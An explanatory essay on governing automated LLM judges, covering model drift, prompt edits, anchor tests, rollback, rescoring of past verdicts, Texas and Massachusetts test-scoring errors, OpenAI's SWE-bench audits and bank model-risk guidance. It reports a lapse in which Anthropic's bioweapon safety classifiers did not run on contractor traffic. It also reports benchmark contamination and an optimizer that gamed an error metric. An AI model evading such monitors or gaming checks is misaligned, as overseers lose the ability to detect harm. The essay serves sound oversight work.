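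Suppliers can keep a model but alter its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, or retire it and redirect requests to another. *Auditing a Moving Target* points out that in both cases the customer keeps using the same model name, and nothing in the response reveals the change.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, another had not changed, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary cases. A company that followed only one average might have missed these changes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found no drift in GPT-4o-mini. The model repeated 97.2 percent of its earlier decisions on identical texts, and the average did not change. Neither study was mainly about drift, so they don't establish how often hosted models drift.

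Better measurements exist for replacements that the user makes knowingly. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The models are downloadable, so the researchers could fix the exact versions and be sure nothing else had changed. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on the anchor proposals, but the difference on the others could have been chance.

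The new Mistral's scores had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. It gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although its comments still described each one's particular defects. Its average score also rose, so an analyst who watched only the average would have concluded that it had become more lenient. The analyst therefore needs to watch how often each score occurs and whether the ranking of items changes.

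Some of the changes in ranking were noise. When a new version of Mistral replaced the old one, 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. But many also changed when the same version ran twice, and the replacement added only 14 percentage points to that. Without the repeat run, Zhang and Yang would have greatly overstated the effect of the new version.

In another comparison, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Scores on 48 anchors shifted by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two versions placed 12.5 percent of the anchors on opposite sides of the cutoff. On the wider pool of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 33 percent. The anchors overstated Gemma's change and understated this one. Anchors are good for detecting that a judge has changed, but the company needs a random sample of current items to estimate how much difference the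 change makes.

### What pinned versions can prevent

Pinning a judge fixes it to one named release, so the supplier cannot replace it unannounced. The company decides when to upgrade and can first run both versions on its anchors. If the engineer could have pinned the judge but used a name that always points to the latest release, he should answer for any unannounced change.

Pinning a model version does not control how the supplier runs it. The study of moral judgment compared June and August and concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior." The company has more control if it runs a downloadable model on its own machines, but it must then pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker judge. A supplier may also retire the pinned version, which forces the company to switch even if it isn't ready.

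Pinning also doesn't prevent the other three causes of drift. A pinned judge still applies last year's instructions to this year's drafts. It's reasonable to expect the engineer to rerun the anchors often enough to notice a change inside the supplier's systems, but not to prevent one.

### Edited instructions

People often change a judge's instructions to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of testing a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. With its original prompt, the judge matched the reference score exactly in 46.3 percent of cases. Four rewrites, which included stricter definitions, caps on the score for known defects and step-by-step checks, gave results between 42.6 and 46.3 percent. In the last round, Wahi left the criterion unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact matches rose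 to 51.9 percent.

Wahi concludes that rewriting a criterion achieves less than constraining the order of the output. The evidence is thin, because the best prompt matched 28 directories and the original matched 25. Human experts also scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the rest. The study is more convincing as evidence that a sensible edit may achieve nothing. Edits can also do damage. In one of Commey's experiments, adding generic rules to a prompt cut a small model's passes on a test of citing sources from 26 of 30 to 9. That model was answering questions rather than judging answers, but an edit to a judge's prompt could do similar damage.

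Wahi's judge reached 80 percent agreement on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but 51.9 percent on the full set. An engineer should therefore not tune a judge's prompt on the anchors used to detect drift.

In an earlier prototype, an automatic optimizer replaced the whole criterion with a placeholder. The judge then returned ordinary prose, which Wahi's program could not read as scores, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system chose the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake. An analyst could have spotted it by counting the verdicts the program failed to read.

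### New items and new standards

Changes in the items being judged are easy to overlook because the judge itself has not changed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train each of three models to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from older, weaker models attempting difficult mathematics problems. When the judges assessed answers from newer, stronger models instead, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than judges trained on the older ones.

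The newer models were also stronger, so the study can't separate the effects of age and ability. A general-purpose judge working from a prompt may be less sensitive than these trained judges. But an anchor set of the older models' answers would not have revealed the fall. If the kettle company upgrades its chatbot, the engineer needs labels on the new chatbot's drafts, and whoever upgrades it has to tell him.

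There is less evidence on how quickly an organization's own standard changes. People revise their criteria as they grade, and sometimes the facts behind the criteria change. Li and colleagues note that clinical guidelines evolve continually, yet only one of their 49 medical studies gave its judge real-time updates. When a guideline changes, some anchor labels become wrong, and an outdated judge can still agree with them perfectly. People therefore need to relabel the anchors periodically and replace some, keeping enough of the old set to compare one period with the next.

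### Counting overrides

Some proposed alarms are based on how often people reject the judge's verdicts. Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework for medical judges that includes a formal review when people override more than 15 percent of verdicts. They also suggest an alert when the judge's performance on a fixed set of cases departs from its baseline by more than 5 percent.

Li and colleagues cite no study or test to support the 15 percent threshold, so hospitals should treat it as a guess at a reasonable starting point. The override rate also depends on the reviewers as well as the judge. In Model A's first week, reviewers who caught every bad reply would have overridden 25 percent of the passes and triggered a review. If they had caught only two bad replies in ten, they would have overridden 5 percent and triggered no review, even though the judge was just as bad.

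A sudden change in how often staff override the automated judge's verdicts is worth investigating, and counting overrides takes little extra work if staff already review the verdicts. To interpret the override rate, the company needs to know what share of the judge's errors its reviewers catch, which it can estimate by planting wrong verdicts among the ones they review.

The 5 percent alert has a similar weakness. On a set of 50 cases, a net change of three verdicts is enough to trigger it. Whether three is unusual depends on how much that judge varies from run to run, which the hospital has to measure for itself.

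### Limits, recipients and responses

The kettle company's analyst already has a chart, but it can protect customers only if the company decides in advance what result is bad enough to require action, whom to tell and what that person must do.

Control limits show only what is unusual for this judge, so a judge that has been bad since its first day can stay within them for years. The company therefore also needs a limit based on harm. At the costs assumed earlier, the judge should stop releasing replies unsupervised once more than 10 percent of those it passes are bad.

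Drift alerts should go to a named person with the authority to stop the judge, not to a shared mailbox. The response should also be compulsory, at least until someone has found the cause. Dussert proposes building the response into the software that manages AI models. A model moves from testing through human approval into production, and then into quarantine if its behavior drifts. The same arrangement would work for a judge.

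The company's rule might require the engineer to rerun the 200 anchors every Monday and, if agreement falls below 174, to repeat the run the same day. If the second result is also below 174, he tells the head of operations that afternoon. Staff then read every reply about refunds before it goes out, until she has seen new test results and approved the judge again in writing. The rule should name both people and someone who can act when the head of operations is away.

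## Retraining, rolling back and correcting past verdicts

Suppose the rule about Monday tests works. One Monday in November, the kettle company's judge agrees with the staff's labels on only 170 of the 200 anchors. A repeat run gives 171, so staff start reading every reply about refunds. The engineer traces the fault to a new release of the judge model, which he installed in October. He and the head of operations have to decide what to do with the judge, and then with the replies it has passed since then.

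### Choosing a remedy

The head of operations can suspend the judge immediately, but only if staff can take over its work. Reading all 1,000 weekly drafts at two minutes each would take them about 33 hours. If nobody has set those hours aside, a manager with a growing queue may let drafts go out unread, which is worse than using a mediocre judge.

Restoring the previous version is often the quickest lasting remedy, because the company already knows how well it performed. But the old version may have its own faults, as OpenAI's did when it rolled back GPT-4o. Restoring it also won't help if the cause is a change in the drafts or in the staff's standard.

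Adjusting the threshold is enough if the judge still ranks replies correctly but its probabilities have shifted. If a new release gave every reply twice the old probability of being bad, doubling the threshold would restore the old verdicts. Adjusting the threshold can't fix a judge that can no longer tell good items from bad ones, which was nearly the case with the new Mistral.

Revising the criterion or retraining the model takes longer and produces a new judge that needs its own test. If no version is good enough at the costs the head of operations has set, she should withdraw the judge and give the work back to people. She makes the choice, but the engineer has to tell her what error rates to expect from each option.

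### Restoring everything together

Suppose that in October the engineer noticed that the new release gave higher probabilities, and raised the threshold from 10 to 20 percent. He did not notice that the release was also worse at judging returns. In November he restores the old model but forgets to reset the threshold. The old model estimates a 15 percent chance that a reply promising a late refund is bad, so the system releases a reply it would have held in September.

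The criterion and the input format can cause the same trouble. The engineer may have cut examples from the criterion because the new release didn't need them, though the old model did. Or a colleague may have moved the delivery date from its own line in the order record into a long shipping history, where the old model tends to miss it. The company should save the model, criterion, threshold, settings and input format as one numbered version and restore them together. The engineer can then rerun the anchors to check that the old results have returned.

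The returns policy is an exception. If the company shortened its returns period in October, the restored judge needs the current policy, in the layout that the old version uses.

### Stored inputs and retired models

To judge an old reply again, the company needs the customer's question, the draft, the policy and the order record as they were when the judge first assessed the reply. Looking up the order again may not be enough. Once the customer has posted her kettle back, the record may read "returned," and the judge would be assessing a different case.

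These records contain personal details, so the company should not keep them forever. But it can correct its mistakes only as far back as its records go. If its monthly check covers only 50 drafts, a small decline can go unnoticed for months, so a company that deletes its inputs after three months will often find the fault too late to repair all the damage.

If the supplier has retired the old model, the engineer can't restore it and has to treat any successor as a new judge. He can run the successor on the same drafts and see where it differs, but only if he kept the old model's inputs and verdicts. Weekly pass rates aren't enough for that comparison. A company that could not cope without its judge should test a second model in advance, preferably one it can run on its own machines.

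### Running two judges side by side

The safest way to replace a judge is to run the new one alongside it for a few weeks. Both judge every draft, but only the old judge's verdicts have any effect. Where they disagree, a member of staff decides which verdict is right without knowing which judge gave it. If the old judge's verdicts are too poor to use, staff have to make the decisions during the trial.

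Suppose the old and new judges disagree on 80 of 1,000 drafts, and staff agree with the new judge on 50 and the old one on 30. Each verdict is a pass or a fail, so exactly one judge is right about each of the 80. The new judge is therefore right about 20 more drafts, making its accuracy two percentage points higher. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

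Staff should also read a random sample of the other 920 drafts, because reading the 80 can't show how many errors the judges share. If they read 100 and find that both judges were wrong about 6, the judges probably share about 55 errors. The new judge then makes about 85 errors in total and the old one about 105.

The new judge could still be the worse choice. Suppose the 50 drafts it got right were all good replies that the old judge would have held, and the 30 it got wrong were all bad replies that the old judge would also have held. At the earlier costs of $1 for holding a good reply and $9 for releasing a bad one, switching would save $50 a week but add $270 a week in losses.

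In that case the new judge would also pass 80 more drafts than the old one. On a chart of weekly pass rates, the chatbot would seem to improve by eight points at the switch. The analyst should mark the break on the chart and show both judges' figures for the weeks when they overlapped. She shouldn't add eight points to all the earlier figures, because the gap depends on the kind of drafts being judged and may have been different in the spring. If the head of operations needs a continuous series, the engineer can have the new judge assess a sample of stored drafts from each earlier month.

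### Labels that the old judge has influenced

If the engineer retrains the judge, the easiest labels to collect are the decisions staff have already made while working with it. These are often the wrong labels to use because reviewers who see a verdict tend to accept it, as Schroeder and colleagues found. Some of the judge's own mistakes will therefore enter the training data as human judgments. After several rounds, the judge may agree with its labels more closely without getting any better.

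The judge can distort the labels even if staff never see its verdicts, because it affects which drafts they read. Suppose staff read only the 300 drafts that the judge held last month and decide that 100 of them were good. The new labels contain 100 examples of the judge being too strict and none of it being too lenient, since nobody read the drafts it passed. Retraining the judge on these labels would probably make it more lenient, including about returns, where it was already too lenient.

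To avoid both problems, the engineer needs people who have not seen the verdicts to label randomly chosen drafts. Texas did something close to this in spring 2024 with the engine that scores most written answers on its state tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, about 10 percent of answers went at random to human scorers, who could not see the engine's scores. A few days after testing ended, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained the engine on part of this sample and used the new version to rescore every answer. If a person had already scored an answer, that person's score was kept.

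Even in this careful procedure, the labels available for retraining came mainly from answers on which two human scorers had agreed. This selection made human scorers look more consistent than they were, so the agency took its figures for human agreement on short answers from the full sample instead. The selection probably also left the engine with too few difficult answers to learn from.

### Repairing past verdicts

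Restoring the old judge in November protects customers who ask about kettles after that, but it doesn't help those who received wrong answers in October. To help them, the engineer has to establish when the fault began, rescore the stored drafts from that date on, and give staff the ones whose verdicts change. The company then has to write to the affected customers and decide what to offer. For those who returned a kettle because the chatbot said they could, the simplest remedy is probably a refund.

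A retrained judge can be less accurate on old items than the judge it replaced. In experiments with mathematics answers, Singh and colleagues used judges trained on newer models' answers to assess older models' answers. The accuracy of these judges ranged from 3.3 percentage points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on the older answers. Training judges continually as the answers changed gave a better balance between old and new answers. The engineer should therefore test the retrained judge on old drafts before using it to correct past verdicts.

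Someone also has to decide whether a correction can leave the person judged with a worse result. A student who has planned her year around a pass has a good claim to keep it, even if a second reader would have failed her. But if an organization corrects only the errors that hurt people, its average result will rise with each round, and it should not present that rise as an improvement.

### Rescoring the STAAR tests in Texas

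The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR, affect whether students graduate or have to take remedial classes. The state also uses them to grade schools from A to F, and after several years of poor results it can replace a district's elected school board. The redesigned tests have six to seven times as many written answers as before. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, because an automated engine would do most of the scoring.

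The engine, which was trained on human scores, began scoring in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine scores every English-language answer first. At least a quarter then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. Some of these are chosen at random, and most of the rest are answers that the engine flags as unusual or scores with low confidence, often because they lie on the border between two scores. In spring 2024, nearly 5 percent of essays got a zero without any human check because they had eight words or fewer, and nearly 4 percent because they were mostly copied text.

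If a district or a parent doubts a score, the district can ask for a person to score the answer again. The state received 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to a Texas Tribune report carried by the San Antonio television station KSAT. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 reviews. Computers had first assigned 58 percent of those scores and people 42 percent. Scores changed for fewer than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading answers.

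The agency defends its system as a hybrid in which human experts guide the scoring. Its spokesman told the Tribune that scoring everything by hand would take four or five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. Officials also say that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, does not learn from one answer to the next. Several districts sued, arguing that automated scoring had compromised the validity of the tests.

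### Why the Texas figures are not error rates

A critic could cite the higher scores Dallas received on 34 percent of the tests it submitted for rescoring in 2026, and the agency could reply that fewer than 0.5 percent of answers changed. Neither figure is an error rate, because districts chose which tests to submit and chose them in different ways. The results in the table come from KSAT's main report and its survey of local districts, *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

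| District | Tests submitted, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% had higher scores |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | 597 | 144 scores changed (24%) |
| Northside | 60 | 3 reached a higher performance level (5%) |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 had higher scores |
| North East | None | |

Northside used a statistical model to find promising schools and submitted tests from only one. Another district submitted tests from students who were two points short of the next performance level. The scoring in Somerset was surely not fifteen times worse than in Northside, and Northside's count included only changes of level.

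The 0.5 percent figure has the opposite problem, because it counts every answer that nobody reread as correctly scored. It also omits scores that were too high, because the agency never lowers a score in these reviews, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

Some scores would rise on a second reading even if people had done all of the scoring. In spring 2024, two people scoring the same short answer agreed 84.8 percent of the time, so a second reader would give a different score to about 15 percent of randomly chosen short answers, and about half of those scores would go up. Readers disagreed more often on essays. When they scored the quality of ideas from 0 to 3, two readers agreed on 60 to 69 percent of essays, depending on the grade.

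If people gave the first score on a quarter of the answers, but 42 percent of the scores later raised were theirs, then a human score was roughly twice as likely to be raised as an engine score. This doesn't show that people were twice as careless, because many of the answers they scored were ones the engine had found difficult. We also don't know how many of the disputed scores came from people and how many from the engine.

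The random sample from 2024 is much better evidence. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other. An expert had settled some of the disputed human scores, so the engine was compared with a more reliable score than a single reader would give. The contractor had also trained the engine on part of the same sample. The result suggests that the engine agreed with people roughly as often as they agreed with one another, at least on short answers that year, but it doesn't show that a particular child's score was right.

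### Who looked for the errors

School districts did most of the work of finding doubtful scores. More than 250 districts and charter networks submitted requests in 2026, after their staff read essays and analyzed results. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to press coverage and to superintendents talking to each other. If she is right, a student's chance of having an essay reread depended partly on whom her superintendent knew.

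A district pays $50 for each test whose score does not rise. At its success rate, Dallas would owe about $168,000 for its requests in 2026. The fee discourages frivolous requests, but it also leads districts to choose the tests whose scores are most likely to rise. North East submitted no requests because it decided that rescoring would not benefit its scores or its schools' ratings. A district can decide this even when one of its students has lost a point she deserved. A parent who disagrees can't request rescoring herself, because the district's testing staff must submit the form. The request also has to arrive in time, because under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, corrections made after a data-checking period do not count toward a school's rating.

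The delay itself also does harm. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring in 2025 came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in a basketball period. The results arrived weeks after the school year had ended, so those students had spent part of the summer believing they had failed.

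The state has since taken over some of the work. House Bill 8 requires automatic rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency started early, in December 2025. A person now rescores the essay of any student who is one point short of the next level on a reading test, at no charge. In Northside, the process affected 23 percent of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. This is an improvement because students no longer depend on their district knowing how to request a rescore. But it still misses students whose essays lost two points, and it selects essays where one point would change the student's level, which aren't necessarily the ones the engine most often gets wrong.

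Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes another repair that year, which did not involve the engine. Experts reviewed questions that students answer with a typed word, number or phrase, and could decide, for example, that "ferst" deserved credit where the answer was "first." About 27,200 students gained credit, and the agency updated the affected ratings without waiting for appeals. A computer can find every student who typed an accepted misspelling, but finding every essay that deserved another point for its ideas is much harder.

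### The MCAS fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, a temporary technical problem gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts MCAS tests, or about 0.2 percent, according to the Boston.com report *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state's education department said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 1,400 essays come to nearly ten per district. Perhaps one or two was typical and a few districts had many more.

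A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July while comparing students' essays with their scores. Two scores were off, by one and two points. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the district's assistant superintendent thought it deserved 6. The state had released preliminary results to give districts time to report such discrepancies. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state says the problem was resolved in early August. The department gave its public account after the broadcaster NBC10 reported the errors.

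People also score 10 percent of MCAS essays as a check on the AI. If those essays were a random sample, about 140 of the faulty ones should have been among them. But 140 errors in 75,000 essays would hardly change the average agreement between AI and human scores. In Texas, the engine and human scorers differed by more than one point on ideas in 7 to 13 percent of essays, so a few extra disagreements would be hard to notice. A better check for this kind of fault would have a person review every essay that the AI scored zero and a human reader gave nearly full marks.

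The errors were easier to correct than in Texas because they had a single technical cause. Once Cognia had identified that cause, it could look for other affected essays, including those whose teachers had noticed nothing. But the investigation began only because one teacher reread their students' work and reported what looked wrong.

### Withdrawing SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks of AI programming ability in 2026 because their automated grading was unreliable. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then pass or fail its code. These tests are ordinary programs, but like AI judges, they can reject good work.

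OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when experts selected 500 problems from 1,699. In February 2026 it published an audit of the benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation," but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

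The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where we would expect more bad tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500, and the 362 problems outside that group may contain more. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

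Later in the year OpenAI audited that benchmark as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The engineers formed their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis, which reduces its influence but may not remove it. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

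In February OpenAI had chosen Pro partly because it showed fewer signs that models had seen the answers. But OpenAI had not yet audited Pro's tests in the way that had exposed the faults in Verified. The engineer at the kettle company would make a similar mistake if he replaced a judge that was too lenient about returns with one he had tested only for bias toward length.

The flaws in Pro also make its published scores hard to correct. Some tests reject correct code, which lowers a score, while others are so incomplete that they accept unfinished work, which raises it. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. Even if only 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could account for at most 72.6 percentage points of that score, so at least 7.7 points must have come from broken tasks.

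OpenAI did not recalculate any published scores in either announcement. For Pro, it advised developers to examine their results carefully. Someone who finds an old score in a product announcement therefore has to know about the audits to interpret it. Developers who kept their models' results for each task could remove the broken tasks and publish a new score beside the old one. If they also kept the code that the models wrote, they could rerun it against repaired tests. Neither correction would remove the advantage of a model that had seen the answers in training.

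## Naming who answers inside an organization

A company could try to avoid all these duties by borrowing an argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias meant as a warning. In a 2004 paper, he observed that we usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may do things neither of them could have foreseen, and Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for those actions. He called this the "responsibility gap." He concluded that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything they do.

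Most automated judges don't learn in use, but part of the argument still applies to them, because nobody can predict how a language model will judge a particular reply. The usual answer is that people still decide whether to deploy the judge, how to test it and when to stop it. The engineer could not have predicted that Model A would pass the kettle reply, but he had found that it passed 24 of 40 bad replies about returns. A head of operations who let it release replies about returns was therefore accepting that it would pass roughly that share of the bad ones.

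This answer works only for faults that a reasonable test would find. Suppose an odd combination of words makes the judge pass a bad reply once in every 10,000 drafts. The company would send about five of these replies a year, and it could label hundreds of drafts a month without finding one. Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for those five, but someone can still have the job of explaining what happened and refunding the customers.

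The answer also establishes only that people jointly control the judge. If the engineer who tests it can't stop it, and the head of operations, who can, never sees the tests, the problem of many hands remains. Unlike the rare fault, the company created this part of the gap itself and can close it by deciding who does what.

### Six duties and their owners

For the customer-service judge, the company could divide the work like this:

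| Duty | Owner | Evidence the owner must hold | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the judge model | Engineer | Both error rates on the company's own replies, by subject; the exact version in use | Reject, pin or replace a model |
| Specifying the criterion | Product manager | The record of versions and decided cases; notice of every policy change | Change the criterion and what the judge sees |
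| Approving the use | Head of operations | The engineer's results; the cost of each kind of error; the share of errors that reviewers catch | Refuse a use, or limit the judge to giving advice |
| Monitoring | Analyst | Weekly anchor results; new labels from staff who have not seen the verdicts | Order tests and labels; take an alarm straight to the head of operations |
| Stopping | Head of operations (a named deputy when she is away) | The alarm, and the limit agreed in advance | Suspend the judge; move staff to reading drafts |
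| Repairing past verdicts | Customer service manager | Stored drafts, verdicts and order records; the date the fault began | Have drafts rescored; write to customers; pay refunds |

The owner does not have to do all the work. The engineer will probably run the rescoring, for example, but the customer service manager has to make sure that it happens and that customers hear about it. Each duty has a single owner so that nobody can leave it to someone else.

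The analyst now runs the Monday test. Under the rule described earlier, the engineer reran the anchors himself, so he was checking a model he had chosen. The analyst has less reason to hope for a good result. The head of operations has a conflict like the engineer's, since she approved the judge and benefits from a short queue, but she can't easily give up the power to stop the judge without also giving up control of her staff. The limit agreed in advance leaves her less room to decide that a bad result is tolerable.

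### An alarm that nobody acts on

Suppose the supplier changes the model on a Tuesday night without telling anyone, and the judge begins to pass ten more bad replies every working day. The following Monday morning, the analyst reruns the 200 anchors. The judge agrees with the labels on 169, then on 171 in a repeat run, both below the minimum of 174. The analyst emails the head of operations and copies in the engineer. The head of operations is on holiday for two weeks and has not named a deputy. The engineer reads the message, assumes the head of operations is dealing with it, and goes back to work. By the time the head of operations returns, customers have received 130 extra bad replies, 30 before the analyst's email and 100 after it.

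The supplier caused all 130, but whether it owes the company an explanation depends on what it promised about changes. The engineer should answer for the first 30 if he could have pinned the model and didn't. If he couldn't, nobody in the company is to blame for them, because a weekly test is a reasonable precaution and it worked.

Most of the blame for the other 100 belongs to the head of operations. She had the duty and the power to stop the judge, and she lacked the information only because she had not arranged for anyone to receive it during her holiday, which was predictable. If she had asked for a deputy and her own manager had refused, much of the blame would be his. The analyst did what the table required, but if she received an automatic reply about the holiday and left it at that, she could have done more.

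The engineer's case is harder because he knew that the judge was failing, though stopping it was not his duty and he had no power to do it. A table of duties can encourage this sort of silence, because everyone can see that the problem is someone else's responsibility. One remedy is to let any owner pause the judge but only the head of operations restart it. Another is to have the system hold every draft about refunds if nobody has acknowledged an alarm by the end of the day.

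If she had been at her desk, read the alarm and left the judge running because the queue was long, the failure would have been different. She would have made a decision that her manager could ask her to defend. At $9 for each bad reply, the 50 extra errors a week cost the company $450. If most of them concerned refunds, and staff could have read the week's 200 refund drafts in under seven hours, she would find it hard to justify waiting.

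### When one person holds every role

In a shop with five employees, the founder may choose the model, write the criterion, approve its use and read the results. She clearly answers for the judge, but nobody else can easily notice her mistakes. If she misunderstands her supplier's warranty, she will write the misunderstanding into the criterion and label the test replies the same way, so the judge's verdicts will match her labels and the test won't reveal the error.

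She can remove some of this risk without hiring anyone. She can label drafts before she looks at the judge's verdicts and, before she runs the test, write down what result would make her stop the judge. Every few months, an employee who answers the phone could label 50 drafts using only the written criterion and the shop's policies, which would take less than two hours. Any disagreement is worth discussing, whichever of them is right. The employee also needs to know how to switch the judge off. If nobody can cover for the founder when she is ill, the judge should only give advice until she is back.

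### What American bank regulators recommend

Banks have perhaps the most developed approach to dividing these duties, because they have long used statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to. In 2011 two American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that such models are wrong or misused. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

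The agencies recommend that a bank identify the individuals responsible for each key activity, from developing a model to validating and monitoring it. They warn about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and the people who validate them. Internal auditors check whether the people assigned to validation are doing it properly, but generally should not repeat the validation themselves.

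The most useful idea for automated judges is "effective challenge," which means critical analysis of a model at any stage of its life. The people who do it need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get the model changed. An owner with a duty, information and power can fairly be held accountable, but can still be wrong. Independence gives someone else a reason to point this out. At the kettle company, the analyst can challenge the engineer only if he doesn't decide her pay and the head of operations takes her findings seriously.

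SR 26-2 also describes an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing, with enough information to understand their risks separately and together. Several models may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at once. If the kettle company uses one supplier's model to judge chatbot replies, staff emails and supplier invoices, a single update could disrupt all three uses. Without an inventory, the three owners might each investigate alone.

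An inventory of judges should also record where each one is supposed to run. For example, Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. According to a news item on the online trading platform Webull, the company said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have exposed the gap, because they never ran on those conversations.

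Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks continue to monitor models as products, customers and market conditions change, and have procedures for responding to problems. The amount of work depends on a model's purpose and how much the bank relies on it, so a minor model may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check.

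A bank that buys a model from a supplier is still responsible for checking it. The agencies accept that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they recommend that the bank validate the product, monitor its results, and document and justify any changes it makes to suit its business. For a judge, those would include changes to the criterion and the threshold. The engineer at the kettle company therefore couldn't defend himself by saying the supplier had tested the model.

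### The limits of SR 26-2

SR 26-2 does not cover most of the judges discussed so far. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving." A general-purpose language model that judges replies is therefore outside the guidance, even at a large bank. A scoring engine that a bank trained on past human decisions might fall within it if the engine is not generative. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems based on their existing practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

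The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, so an examiner can't criticize a bank solely for having no named owner for a model. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices."

The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. That definition suits a regulator concerned with the soundness of banks, but it does not obviously cover losses to applicants whom a model wrongly refuses. The agencies say the guidance reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but they give no figures showing that banks with effective challenge make fewer mistakes. This approach still seems a sensible way to organize the work, and a company outside banking can adopt it without waiting for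 better evidence. The company should also consider harm to other people when it decides which judges matter most.

### How Anthropic divides the work of evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, recommends "clear ownership" of each set of tests. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it most effective for dedicated evaluation teams to own the core infrastructure while subject experts and product teams write most of the test tasks and run the evaluations. The company also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, because the people closest to users are best placed to define success.

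Anthropic's arrangement differs from the bank model, in which people independent of the developers challenge their work. One advantage is that a product manager who has read hundreds of complaints about returns will write better test cases than a validator who has read none. But the product team also wants to launch, and it runs the tests that could delay the launch. A company could combine the two approaches by having the product team write most of the test cases and someone outside the team keep a separate set and report the results.

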